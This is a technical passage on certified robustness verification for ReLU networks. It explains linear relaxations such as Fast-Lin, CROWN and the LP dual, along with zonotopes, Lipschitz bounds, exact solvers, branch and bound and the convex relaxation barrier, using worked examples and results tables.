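In the first layer after the perturbation, each pre-activation is linear in δ, so the dual norm gives its exact range. For the second layer, the program treats each pre-activation as the network's output and runs the backward calculation with the first layer's ranges, once for a lower bound and once for an upper bound. It then moves on to the third layer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compute all the ranges this way in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

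Each range must contain every value that the pre-activation can take, because outside the range the upper line may fall below the ReLU. A range that is too wide still gives a valid bound, but a weaker one. If the program in the example used −1 to 3 for z₂ instead of −0.5 to 2.5, the upper line would be 0.75(z₂ + 1). The bound on the margin would fall from 0.25 to 0, and the certificate would be lost. Wong and Kolter explain that loose ranges let an adversary choose values in the later layers that no actual input produces.

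Most of the computing time goes into finding the ranges. For m layers of n units each, Zhang and colleagues put the total at order m²n³, because finding the ranges for each layer takes on the order of n³ steps for every layer before it. Doubling the depth therefore makes the calculation about four times as long, and doubling the width about eight times as long. An ordinary run of the network takes on the order of mn² steps, and the time for interval arithmetic also grows only linearly with depth. In 2018, CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core to bound a network with more than 10,000 units.

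Wong and Kolter reported that their version needs one pass through the network for every input coordinate and another, starting at an intermediate layer, for every unstable unit. They called this the worst-scaling part of their approach and considered it completely infeasible for images as large as those in ImageNet. To save time, a program can use interval arithmetic for the hidden ranges and run the backward calculation only for the margin. The certificate remains sound, but it is harder to obtain because interval arithmetic gives wider ranges.

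The certified radius no longer has a simple formula, because changing ε changes the ranges, the lines and the coefficients. Weng and colleagues find the radius by binary search, recomputing all the ranges for each trial value. Wong and Kolter use Newton's method and report that it takes five or six steps. In either case, each value of ε that passes has its own complete proof, so stopping the search early gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

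### Choosing the lower slope

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. The main methods differ in how they choose it.

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The upper and lower bounds on any quantity then have the same coefficients, which the program has to compute only once.

CROWN sets α = 1 if u is at least |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the ReLU and the lower line. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α, so its minimum is always at α = 0 or α = 1. For the second unit of the example, the area is 0.625 with Fast-Lin's slope of 5/6 and 0.125 with CROWN's slope of 1. According to Roth, CROWN with this rule is equivalent to DeepPoly, which another group developed.

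α-CROWN, a later extension, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers. It starts from some choice of slopes, computes how the final bound changes with each of them and moves them step by step to raise the bound. The program can stop at any step, because every combination of slopes between 0 and 1 is valid. The price is another backward calculation at each step.

All three methods give 0.25 for the margin in the example, where the only unstable unit takes the upper line. Two other outputs that a network could compute from the same hidden units, again at ε = 0.75, show how the methods differ. Both outputs give the second unit a positive coefficient, so its lower line matters.

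| Slope α of the second unit's lower line | Lower bound on ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) | Lower bound on ½ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5/6 (Fast-Lin) | 2.33 | 1.08 |
| 1 (CROWN) | 2.5 | 1 |
| True minimum | 2.5 | 1.25 |

CROWN's slope gives the exact minimum for the first output but a worse bound than Fast-Lin's for the second, where a slope of 1/2 is best. The unit has the same range in both cases, so no rule based only on l and u can give the best slope for both. α-CROWN can, because it adjusts the slope for each output. CROWN's simpler rule still helps on average, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it raised the certified radius by up to 26 per cent over Fast-Lin.

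Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing some of the lines with parabolas. A parabola can follow the bend of the ReLU more closely, but the bound on the margin is then no longer linear in δ. The dual norm therefore no longer gives the worst case, and the program has to search for the minimum. The problem is convex if the parabolas are chosen suitably, and they report that projected gradient descent usually solves it within a few iterations.

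### The same bound from a linear program

Wong and Kolter derived this kind of bound using optimisation theory. They start with a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The variables are the perturbed input and the pre-activation and output of every hidden unit. The equations come from the affine maps, and the inequalities keep each unstable unit inside its triangle and the input inside the ℓ∞ ball. Any real run of the network on a permitted input satisfies these constraints, so the lowest margin in the linear program is a lower bound on the network's true lowest margin.

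A solver could find this minimum, but it would need a variable for every unit and a separate run for every image and rival class. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using the dual problem. Every minimization linear program has a dual maximization problem, and the dual objective's value at any point that satisfies the dual's constraints is a lower bound on the original minimum, even if that point is not optimal.

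The dual variables can be computed like the signals in a network that runs backwards. The calculation starts from the negative of the margin's coefficients and multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix, from the last layer to the first. A value passes unchanged through a unit that is always on and becomes zero at a unit that is always off. At an unstable unit, the calculation multiplies a positive value by u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, and a negative value by any α between 0 and 1, the slope of the lower line. The signs are opposite to those in the earlier backward calculation because Wong and Kolter start from the negated coefficients.

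The dual norm enters through the constraints on the input. Each coordinate has one constraint that keeps it at or below xᵢ + ε and one that keeps it at or above xᵢ − ε. Call their multipliers pᵢ and qᵢ, neither of which may be negative. Together the two constraints contribute

−(xᵢ + ε)pᵢ + (xᵢ − ε)qᵢ = −xᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) − ε(pᵢ + qᵢ).

The backward pass fixes the difference νᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ. The total is largest when one of the two multipliers is zero, so pᵢ + qᵢ = |νᵢ|. Summing over the coordinates gives −x·ν − ε‖ν‖₁, where ‖ν‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of ν. Wong and Kolter note that if another ℓp norm limits the input change, the only difference is that its dual norm replaces the ℓ1 norm.

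In the example, the two hidden units have dual values −1 and 5/6, so ν = (−1/6, −11/6) at the input. The term −x·ν is 13/6. The norm term subtracts 0.75 × 2 = 3/2, and the constant part of the upper line subtracts another 5/12. The total is 1/4, the same bound as before.

In their experiments, Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l) and justify the choice by a separate argument about the shape of the triangle. Weng and colleagues point out that the ranges are then computed the same way as in Fast-Lin, although they chose Fast-Lin's slopes for speed.

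Roth cites a theorem by Salman and colleagues that, under mild conditions, the dual's best value equals the minimum of the relaxed problem. As long as the ranges stay fixed, adjusting the slopes can therefore raise the bound to that minimum but no higher. In the example, the dual has no free slope because the one unstable unit has a positive dual value. The relaxed problem's minimum is therefore also 0.25, so solving the linear program exactly would not improve the bound.

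### Why enclosing each unit separately has a limit

The remaining loss in the example comes from the triangle, which is built only from the range of z₂ and not from how z₂ depends on the two inputs. In larger networks, enclosing each unit separately also allows combinations of outputs that no single input can produce. Roth calls the resulting limit the single-neuron relaxation barrier. He cites experiments by Salman and colleagues, who solved the linear programs for all hidden units to obtain the tightest ranges that such relaxations allow and still found a considerable gap to exact methods.

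One way past the barrier is to relax several units together. Roth explains k-ReLU, a method that considers each combination of on and off states in a group of k units. Each combination restricts the possible values to a polytope, and the method encloses these polytopes in one convex set. A group of k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ combinations, so the groups must be small.

Roth also mentions a method by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which bounds a unit in terms of all the values that feed into it instead of their weighted sum. This would remove the loss in the example. The margin z₁ − ReLU(z₂) is a concave function of x₁ and x₂ because the first unit is always on and the second has a negative coefficient. A concave function on a square takes its lowest value at a corner, and the tightest convex function below it has the same minimum, which is 0.5 here. Splitting the ball into a part where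 the second unit is on and a part where it is off also gives 0.5. Exact methods that branch on unstable units use this idea.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope carries the perturbation through the layers. It represents every value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables, each between −1 and 1. For an ℓ∞ ball there is one noise variable per input coordinate. Values that depend on the same noise variable stay correlated, so zonotopes avoid much of the loss of precision in interval arithmetic.

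*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains how a zonotope passes through a ReLU network. Affine maps and stable units need no approximation. For each unstable unit, the program encloses the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new noise variable for the position within the band. The lowest value of any quantity is its centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This is again a dual-norm formula, since the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the norm that limits the noise.

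At ε = 0.75, write the inputs of the example as x₁ = 2 + 0.75η₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.75η₂. The tightest parallel band for the second unit has slope 5/6 and height 5/12, which adds a noise variable η₃ with coefficient 5/24. The margin becomes

47/24 + (1/8)η₁ + (11/8)η₂ − (5/24)η₃,

and its lowest value is 0.25, as in the backward calculation. Roth states the general result that DeepZ, a verifier that uses zonotopes, is equivalent to Fast-Lin.

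The true approximation error at a ReLU depends on z, but the new noise variable η₃ varies independently of the inputs, so this dependence is lost. A zonotope must also use the same slope above and below the ReLU, whereas CROWN can choose the lower slope freely. In return, a single forward pass gives the ranges for every layer, although the number of coefficients grows with each unstable unit.

A band that is higher than necessary also loosens the bounds on the output. Athavale and colleagues work through an example with the same hidden units as the example here, inputs between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two units as output. The true output range is 0 to 2, but they obtain 0 to 3. Their band for the unstable unit is twice as high as necessary, and the tightest parallel band lowers the upper limit to 2.5.

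Ordinary zonotopes fit the ℓ∞ ball exactly but not the ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball. Because each noise variable moves independently, an ordinary zonotope with one variable per coordinate has to replace an ℓ2 ball with the box around it. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert and colleagues (2021) avoid this replacement by adding a group of noise variables whose joint ℓp norm is at most 1. If a is the coefficient vector for this group and b is the one for the ordinary noise variables, the lowest value is the centre minus the dual norm of a minus the ℓ1 norm of b.

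The difference appears in the example when the perturbation has ℓ2 norm at most 0.75. An ordinary zonotope uses the box and still gives a margin bound of 0.25. With the ℓ2 limit on the noise, z₂ ranges only from −0.06 to 2.06, and the bound rises to 0.49. The true minimum margin is 0.5.

### Lipschitz constants

If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, a perturbation of size ε changes the margin by at most Lε, so a margin of m certifies a radius of m/L. A global constant holds for all inputs, so one calculation is enough for every image. But it gives only the margin's greatest rate of change, not where in the input space or in which direction that rate occurs.

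Multiplying the operator norms of the layers gives such a constant with the least computation. The operator norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. In the example, each layer can double the ℓ∞ size of a change, so L = 4, which certifies a radius of 2/4 = 0.5. Like interval arithmetic, this method does not account for the cancellation between the two hidden units.

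The losses multiply as the network gets deeper. On a three-layer digit classifier with 1,024 units per hidden layer, Weng and colleagues obtained an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00007 from the product of norms, compared with 0.022 from Fast-Lin.

An exact global constant requires the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns that occur, and there are usually far too many patterns to check. The example has only four. The gradient of the margin is (0, 2) when both units are on, (1, 1) when only the first is on, (−1, 1) when only the second is on, and zero when both are off. The largest ℓ1 norm is 2, so L = 2 and the certified radius is 1, which is exact.

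Weng and colleagues' second method, Fast-Lip, finds a constant that holds only inside the ball. It fixes the stable units in their known states, lets each unstable unit be on or off, and bounds each coordinate of the gradient separately. In the example at ε = 0.75, the gradient is (0, 2) or (1, 1), depending on the second unit. The coordinates are at most 1 and 2, which gives L = 3, although both gradients have an ℓ1 norm of 2. The bound is loose because the two coordinates reach their largest values under different activation patterns.

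Relaxations can also bound the change for all inputs at once. In *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) carry the difference between a perturbed and an undisturbed run backwards through the network. When a unit's pre-activation changes, its output changes by between zero and that change. Two lines therefore bound the output change, whatever the undisturbed value was, and the ℓ1 norm then turns the final linear bound into a number.

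In the example with ε = 0.75, this method bounds the drop in margin at 2.25 for any input, whereas the true maximum is 1.5. It therefore certifies every input with a margin above 2.25, but not (2, 1), whose margin is 2. The method ignores each unit's undisturbed value, so it cannot take into account that the first unit is far from switching.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at (2, 1) | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
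|---|---|---|
| Product of operator norms | 2 − 4ε | 0.5 |
| Difference between two runs, for all inputs | 2 − 3ε | 2/3 |
| Fast-Lip, for ε above 0.5 | 2 − 3ε | 2/3 |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN or zonotope, for ε above 0.5 | 2.5 − 3ε | 5/6 |
| Exact global Lipschitz constant | 2 − 2ε | 1 |

The exact global constant does best here because the margin's gradient has the same ℓ1 norm in every region except the one where both units are off. But for the earlier one-input network with margin 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.2), the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.1. The linear relaxation certifies every radius below the true value of 0.3, because the worst perturbation lies at the end of the unit's range, where the upper line touches the ReLU.

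## Comparison with exact solvers and attacks

In a network with thousands of units, the true robust radius is usually unknown, so researchers bound it between the certified radius and the size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds. For the example network at the input (2, 1), the linear relaxation certifies every radius below 5/6. One step of the sign attack moves the input to (2, 1 − ε), which produces a tie at ε = 1. These two results alone would place the true radius between 5/6 and 1.

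A wide gap between the certified radius and the size of the smallest perturbation found by an attack may mean that the certificate is loose or that the attack missed a smaller perturbation. An exact solver can be used to determine which is the case, if it finishes.

Many experiments instead fix ε and estimate the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one permitted perturbation, including no perturbation. Suppose that among 1,000 images, an attack finds errors for 60 and a certificate proves 880 correct throughout the ball. The robust error then lies between 6 and 12 per cent, and the other 60 images remain undecided.

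### Why exact answers are hard

Finding the exact radius is NP-complete, and Weng and colleagues prove that even a guaranteed approximation is hard in the ℓ1 norm. If the true radius is r₀ and an algorithm certifies r, its approximation ratio is r₀/r. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n units, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. The proof translates set-cover problems into networks. A set-cover problem asks for the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. A good approximation of the radius would give a good approximation of the smallest cover, and such an approximation is known to be hard to find.

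This theorem concerns the worst networks. One might hope that such networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, and that a little random noise would make them easy to verify. A similar argument explains why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its bad worst cases. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, rules out this hope under the following conditions:

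- An adversary chooses the network. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and the results are clipped to lie between −2 and 2 and rounded to a fixed binary grid.
- The verifier must decide whether the output stays at or below a threshold for all inputs between 0 and 1. It must be sound and complete for every noisy network.
- For every network the adversary might choose, the running time, averaged over the noise, must be polynomial in the size of the network and the number of bits in its parameters.

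If such a verifier existed, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most researchers believe is impossible. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden unit has at most three inputs and all original coefficients lie between −1 and 1.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each clause of the formula contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and is satisfied if at least one literal is true. A true literal has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. For each clause, the network sums (2/3)ReLU(v − 1/2) over the three literal values v and subtracts ReLU(v̄ − 1/3), where v̄ is their mean. If k ≥ 1 literals are true, the result is k/3 − (k − 1)/3 = 1/3. If none is true, the result is 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 cannot give a larger output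 than the best input of 0s and 1s. The largest output of the network is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once.

Distinguishing formulas whose m clauses can all hold at once from formulas in which at most nine tenths can is NP-hard. The network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average and changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula with high probability.

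The inputs between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around their midpoint, so the result applies to questions of the same form as robustness certification. The theorem rules out only a fast exact method that works for every starting network. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

### How exact solvers work

One approach writes the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable unit with pre-activation z between l and u and output r receives a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

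r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force r = z. When a = 0, the first and third force r = 0. If a can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the last two allow r to rise to u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The solver uses such relaxations to discard combinations of states that cannot contain the worst case, but it may still have to examine a great many.

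Reluplex, an early exact solver, also starts from linear constraints and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. It could take several hours on one input to a network with five input variables, five outputs and 300 hidden units.

A third approach searches the linear regions in order of distance from the input. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) call their version GeoCert. It keeps a list of the region faces and decision boundaries found so far, sorted by distance. If a face is nearest, GeoCert crosses it and adds the faces and decision boundaries of the region beyond. If a decision boundary is nearest, its distance is the exact radius. In a large network, an enormous number of regions may lie closer than the nearest decision boundary.

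### Early measurements of the gap

Weng and colleagues used networks that classify handwritten digits to compare Fast-Lin with Reluplex and attacks. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii over 100 test images, each with one randomly chosen rival class. The linear-program column shows the result of the best variant that could run on each network.

| Layers and units per hidden layer | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Exact radius | Attack |
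|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 units | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers, 20 units | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers, 1,024 units | 0.031 | 0.034 | not feasible | 0.129 |
| 3 layers, 1,024 units | 0.022 | 0.024 | not feasible | 0.148 |

On the two small networks, the exact radius is 2.5 and 3 times Fast-Lin's lower bound, while the attack's upper bound is only 4 and 19 per cent above the exact radius. Most of the gap between the two bounds therefore comes from the looseness of the certificate. On the larger networks, the attack's bound is 4.2 and 6.7 times Fast-Lin's, but without exact values it is unknown how much of that gap comes from the certificate.

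Solving the linear program barely helped in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 it raised the average radius on the smallest network from 0.63 to 0.92, while the attack gave an upper bound of 1.20. In ℓ1, Fast-Lip certified 4.86 on the same network, more than Fast-Lin (3.93) or the linear program (4.68). Fast-Lip bounds each coordinate of the gradient separately, and the dual of the ℓ1 norm uses only the largest coordinate, so there is no error from adding up maxima that occur under different activation patterns.

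Fast-Lin's advantage was speed. It took 0.16 seconds per image on the two-layer network with 1,024 units, compared with 21 seconds for the linear program. On the small networks it was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, which could not handle digit classifiers with more than about 100 units. CROWN improved on Fast-Lin by up to 26 per cent, which would at best reduce a factor of 3 to about 2.4.

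### Training networks with larger regions

These networks had not been trained to be easy to certify. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* describes how to train networks that are. For each training image, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein add a penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here d_B is the distance from the image to the edge of its linear region, and d_D is the distance to the region's decision boundary, counted as negative if the network misclassifies the image. The penalty is zero once d_B and d_D reach the chosen targets γ_B and γ_D.

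The next table compares ordinary training with this method in the ℓ2 norm. Each range runs from the average certified radius to the average size of the perturbations the Carlini–Wagner attack finds when it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The certified radii come from Wong and Kolter's relaxation, except where the region test gives the exact value. The "exact" columns show the share of test images for which d_D is at most d_B, which means the dual-norm formula gives the true radius.

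| Data and network | Ordinary: range | Ordinary: exact | Penalised: range | Penalised: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 0.33–0.57 | 1.1% | 0.69–0.69 | over 99% |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.08–0.48 | 0.1% | 0.64–0.67 | 94.9% |
| Clothing, 10 hidden layers | 0.05–0.44 | 0.04% | 0.68–1.18 | 9.9% |
| Digits, 1 hidden layer | 0.34–0.98 | 0.02% | 0.69–1.69 | 0.2% |
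| Digits, convolutional | 0.04–1.03 | 0% | 0.38–1.70 | 0% |

The penalty at least doubles the certified radius in every row. In the first three rows, the new radius also exceeds the average size of the attacks that succeeded against the ordinary network. The share of exact solutions varies much more, from nearly all for traffic signs to almost none for digits and none for the convolutional network.

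Test error changed by less than two percentage points on these networks, but it rose from 26 to 42 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Both terms of the penalty matter. With only the d_D term, the ten-layer traffic-sign network had an average certified radius of 0.12, compared with 0.64 with both terms, at a similar test error. Moving the decision boundary away from the input barely increases the certified radius if the units can still switch close to the input.

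Wong and Kolter's relaxation was stronger than the region test alone on the penalised one-layer digit network. It certified an average radius of 0.69, compared with 0.22 from the smaller of d_B and d_D and 0.29 after checking neighbouring regions. The methods agreed on the traffic signs, where nearly every image already had an exact solution.

Croce and colleagues also used the exact solutions to test the Carlini–Wagner attack. They had true radii for 12,596 of the 12,630 traffic-sign test images on the one-layer network. The attack was usually close, but its perturbations were at least 10 per cent too large for 2,330 images, at least 20 per cent too large for 1,145, and 235 per cent too large in the worst case. An attack can therefore be accurate on average but still greatly overestimate the robustness of individual images. The attack took 16,327 seconds, compared with 1,701 for the certificates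 and exact solutions.

### Certifiable and ordinary networks

Adversarial training, a common defence, trains the network on perturbed images found by an attack. It makes later attacks harder but does not necessarily increase the certified radius. In Croce and colleagues' tests of a network with one hidden layer on clothing images, it raised the average size of the attack's perturbations from 0.53 to 1.00 but lowered the average certified radius from 0.18 to 0.11.

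The difference is even clearer at a fixed ε. For a convolutional digit classifier with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, Croce and colleagues combined attacks, Wong and Kolter's certificates and a mixed-integer solver with a limit of 120 seconds per image:

| Training | Test error | Robust error, lower bound | Robust error, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.8% | 3.0% | 100% |
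| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Region penalty | 1.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Region penalty and adversarial training | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

For the adversarially trained network, the searches found errors on only 3 per cent of images, but no method could certify any of the images. This network may be the most robust in the table, or it may have adversarial examples that the searches missed. For the three networks in the last rows, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the robust error on the tested images is known exactly.

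For ℓ∞, the solver spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images for the ordinary network and certified at most 1 per cent of them. For networks trained with the region penalty, it settled at least 99.3 per cent of images in 35 to 79 minutes. Larger regions mean fewer unstable units and therefore fewer combinations to examine. For ℓ2, the solver ran out of time on almost every image.

### The convex relaxation barrier

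Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that a large family of relaxations for certifying ordinary networks has a common limit. These methods enclose each ReLU separately, given a range for its pre-activation, and include Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ and Wong and Kolter's dual method. None can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every unstable unit and the tightest ranges that such programs can provide.

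Some methods never relax the ReLU explicitly. They take the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, which moves each equation r = ReLU(z) into the objective with a multiplier. Salman and colleagues also prove that the best bound from this dual equals the triangle bound when the ranges are the same.

For fixed multipliers, the dual problem splits into one problem per unit. Each minimizes a linear function over the points (z, ReLU(z)) with z between l and u. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The convex hull of these points is the triangle, so the dual gives the same bound for the ReLU as for its relaxation.

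To measure how much the limit matters, Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for each bound on every hidden unit and then for the margins. This took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 nodes. The table gives results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, under ℓ∞ perturbations. The mixed-integer solver had a time limit of one hour per image.

| Training and ε | Attack | Mixed-integer, lower bound | Mixed-integer, upper bound | Best triangle relaxation | Wong and Kolter's method |
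|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The numbers are bounds on the robust error. On the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation lowers Wong and Kolter's upper bound by about 10 percentage points, and the mixed-integer solver lowers it by another 27. At least 27 per cent of the test images therefore have correct and stable decisions that no method in the family can certify. Another 18 per cent remain undecided, and the relaxation's error is larger if some of these decisions are also correct and stable.

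The network in the last row was also trained to be certifiable. Its exact robust error is 14.5 per cent, and even the fast method comes within four percentage points of that.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues compared certified ℓ∞ radii with attacks on ten images from each data set. On digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The ratio was below 1.5 for certifiably trained digit networks and between 1.5 and 2 for all CIFAR-10 networks. Because this experiment used only ten images per data set and had no exact values, it provides weaker evidence about the relaxation itself than the mixed-integer comparison does.

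Useful certificates are still possible despite the barrier. Certified training can produce networks that even a loose relaxation, such as interval arithmetic, can certify. The theorem also does not cover methods that constrain several units together, semidefinite relaxations, or methods that split the problem into cases.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound chooses an unstable unit and splits the permitted perturbations into those for which the unit is on and those for which it is off. It then computes a bound for each part and splits again wherever the bound is not positive. The decision is stable if every part has a positive bound.

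In the example at ε = 0.75, the relaxation gives a margin bound of 0.25, and the true minimum is 0.5. Only the second unit is unstable, so one split is enough:

- Where z₂ ≥ 0, the second unit outputs z₂. The margin is z₁ − z₂ = 2 + 2δ₂, which is at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.
- Where z₂ ≤ 0, the second unit outputs 0. The margin is z₁ = 3 + δ₁ + δ₂, which is at least 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

The smaller of these is 0.5, the exact minimum. For larger ε, the same split gives a bound of 2 − 2ε, so it certifies every radius below the true value of 1.

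The bound of 1.5 in the second part is still too low, because it uses the whole ball and ignores the condition z₂ ≤ 0. β-CROWN includes such conditions without leaving the backward calculation. It gives each one a multiplier β that may not be negative. Since z₂ ≤ 0 in this part, adding βz₂ to the margin can only lower it, so

z₁ + βz₂ = 3 + β + (1 + β)δ₁ + (1 − β)δ₂

is a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. Its lowest value over the ball is 3 + β − 0.75(|1 + β| + |1 − β|). This is 1.5 at β = 0 and reaches its maximum of 2.5 at β = 1, which is the exact minimum where the second unit is off. The dual norm still turns the linear bound into a number, and the program can adjust β together with the slopes of the lower lines.

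Once every unit has a fixed state, the best multipliers give the exact minimum for each part. If no permitted perturbation produces a part's combination of states, the bound can rise without limit, and the program discards that part. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but k unstable units can produce up to 2ᵏ parts.

The choice of which unit to split strongly affects the number of parts. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, study methods that try out several splits before choosing one. A common method, Filtered Smart Branching, makes a shortlist of units, simulates one split for each and compares the resulting bounds. Davis and colleagues simulate two levels of splits, but only near the start of the search, where a poor choice affects everything that follows.

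One of their two implementations scores a split by how many other units it makes stable in each half. If these numbers are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). Making five units stable in each half scores 2.3, whereas nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8. A balanced split is better because the program must settle both halves. In their tests on two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved up to 57 per cent more instances, though this gain was not typical.

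### Constraints that link several units

Another way past the barrier is to describe how units depend on one another. Take the hidden units of the example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, but let both inputs range from −1 to 1. Each pre-activation then ranges from −2 to 2, and the upper line for each output is z/2 + 1. Added together, the two lines give

r₁ + r₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2,

which allows a sum of 3. The true maximum is 2, because z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2. Comparing the values at the four corners of the square proves the stronger constraint r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. This gives the correct maximum, but no constraint on a single unit can express it.

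Computing such constraints for every group of units takes too long in large networks. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small set of units. They choose these units with the rules that branch-and-bound programs use to decide where to split, because those rules already identify units whose separate relaxation is too loose. Adding the method to Marabou solved 49 per cent more queries and reduced running time by 17 per cent on fully connected digit classifiers. These gains are over Marabou's basic version, so they do not show how the method compares with the fastest verifiers.

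Semidefinite relaxations link units through products of their variables. The conditions r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly. The relaxation replaces the products with entries of a matrix and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every matrix of true products satisfies. The bounds are among the tightest available in ℓ2, but the computation becomes impractical above about 10,000 units.

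*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from semidefinite relaxation with the backward calculation used by CROWN. It addresses a weakness of CROWN in the ℓ2 norm. CROWN finds a separate range for each unit, and together these ranges form a box. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of 28 for an image with 784 pixels. CROWN's relaxation must hold throughout the box, including for combinations of values that no permitted perturbation can produce.

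An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds an ellipsoid to the box, but the ellipsoid's axes must line up with the units. A weight matrix usually tilts and stretches the set of possible values, so an aligned ellipsoid can be far too wide in some directions. The 2026 method tracks how the weight matrix transforms the set and replaces the computationally demanding matrix condition with a simpler one that is sufficient for a valid bound.

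SDP-CROWN works well on certifiable networks, which are trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Chiu and colleagues tested their own method on five ordinary digit-recognition and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, using only ℓ2 perturbations. They report gains in verified accuracy of 17 to 57.5 per cent over the best earlier methods, and of 27 to 63.5 per cent with branching.

### A limit on Lipschitz certificates

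Even after training for a small Lipschitz constant, a global constant L certifies the exact radius at every input only if the margin always equals L times the distance to the decision boundary. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, argues that piecewise-linear networks often cannot meet this condition, because this distance can be a curved function of the input.

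Suppose a classifier with two inputs assigns one class where x₁ and x₂ are both at most 0 and the other class everywhere else. For an input with two positive coordinates, the nearest boundary point is the corner (0, 0). In ℓ2, inputs at the same distance from this corner lie on a circular arc, which no finite number of flat pieces can reproduce.

The margin max(x₁, x₂) has the correct decision boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1. At (3, 4), it certifies a radius of 4, while the true radius is 5. Adding a third piece, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, to the maximum leaves the boundary and the constant unchanged and raises the certified radius to 4.95. More pieces would bring the certified radius closer to 5 but require a larger network.

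Leino concludes that piecewise-linear networks need more capacity to make their certificates tight than they need to classify robustly, and he suggests smooth activation functions as an alternative. The argument applies to certificates based on a global constant, so a method that examines the regions around (3, 4) could still find the exact radius.

### Verification competitions

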